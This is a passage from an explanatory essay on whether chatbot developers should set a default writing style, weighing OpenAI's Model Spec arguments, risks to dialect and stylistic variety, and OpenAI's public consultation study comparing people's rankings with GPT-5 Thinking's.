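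A house style also lets hundreds of people work on the same product. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a shared vocabulary for its research, product, safety, legal and communications staff, dozens of whom have written parts of it. Raters need coordination even more, because they never meet. If half of them reward short answers and half reward long ones, the chatbot gets contradictory feedback. But the need for coordination doesn't justify any particular rule, just as the need for everyone to drive on the same side of the road doesn't favour the left. It doesn't require a single style either, since raters could coordinate just as well on two if each task named the one to apply.

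The last argument is about accountability. OpenAI says that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A user who finds ChatGPT too chatty could quote the rule back to the company, and OpenAI says that its compliance tests cover personality and tone. This works only if the rule is precise enough to show whether an answer broke it. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that when people judge particular works, they find they meant different things by those words. A rule in favour of "warm" or "judicious" writing has the same problem. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it wants the Spec to make disagreements clearer and not hide them behind agreeable language.

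### The case against a house style

The comparison with a newspaper fails because of scale. A newspaper's rules govern what appears under its own name, and readers can buy another paper. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, who also use it to write emails, essays and speeches under their own names, so its house style can become part of how they write to each other. Users can ask for something else, but few seem to change the settings. A better reply to this objection would be to limit the house style to occasions when the chatbot speaks for itself. If a user asks for a speech, it should follow the user's earlier writing or ask what they want.

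Critics also worry that if every developer follows the same majority, chatbots may sound alike and unusual styles may become rarer. HUMAINE gives some reason for concern, because its ranking favors even performance over standout strengths. The models at the top tend to have no serious weakness on any of the four detailed ratings, but almost none of them leads on any one, with Claude Fable 5 the main exception. However, a house style may not be the main cause of sameness, because much of the narrowing happens when models learn to imitate examples, before any rater votes. Developers could even use house styles to preserve variety. One company might choose dry understatement and another exuberance, as newspapers do, which would give users more choice than if both followed the votes.

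A guideline may be unfair to minority and regional styles. A direct answer may sound honest to people in one place and rude to people in another. If a guideline asks for "professional" language, raters may mark down a dialect that is professional where its speakers live. Hume would call this a failure of judgement, because he thought a critic should consider a speech from the point of view of its intended audience. A developer could recruit raters who know a style to judge answers written in it.

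If the developer relies on users to ask for a different style, the work falls on the people the default suits least, who may have to explain a way of speaking that others never need to explain. The chatbot could avoid this by picking up the user's style without being asked, but it would have to guess what the user wants, and someone who writes in dialect may not want a machine to imitate it. Matching the user's directness or formality seems safer than copying their vocabulary.

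### Asking the public

Public consultation could make a default more legitimate, and OpenAI has tried it for the Model Spec. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. All the participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

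OpenAI showed each of these people 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values might differ, with four possible answers to each. Participants, who weren't asked to read the Spec, ranked the answers by their own preference, gave reasons, and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, so that OpenAI could compare the two sets of rankings.

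People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of answers at a time, guessing would have given 50%. But the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI admits probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the model rank the answers again without the Spec would show how much the text contributed.

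The study hardly touched style. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the main gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI highlighted no findings about length, layout or humour. The method was also poorly suited to taste, because OpenAI looked for preferences that the whole group shared and used them to propose changes to the Spec, so an even split over a joke would have produced no proposal. OpenAI suggests it could one day offer several defaults that reflect different perspectives.

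Researchers could still learn something about style from the study, because OpenAI published the data. Each ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, so 1,000 people who each ranked at least five sets made at least 30,000 comparisons. Their written reasons may show how often someone rejected an answer for being too long or too cold while accepting what it said.

OpenAI's participants said which answer they preferred, but someone who loves sarcasm may still think that a chatbot shouldn't be sarcastic with strangers. A consultation about taste would need a different question, such as which style people would accept as a default for everyone, given that each person can change it. Answers to the two questions might differ less than a developer would hope, since Leder and colleagues found that private taste is hard to set aside.

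When OpenAI published the October 2026 edition, it again invited comments, asking the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). By then it had removed most of the rules on style, so people who dislike how ChatGPT writes had much less text to object to.
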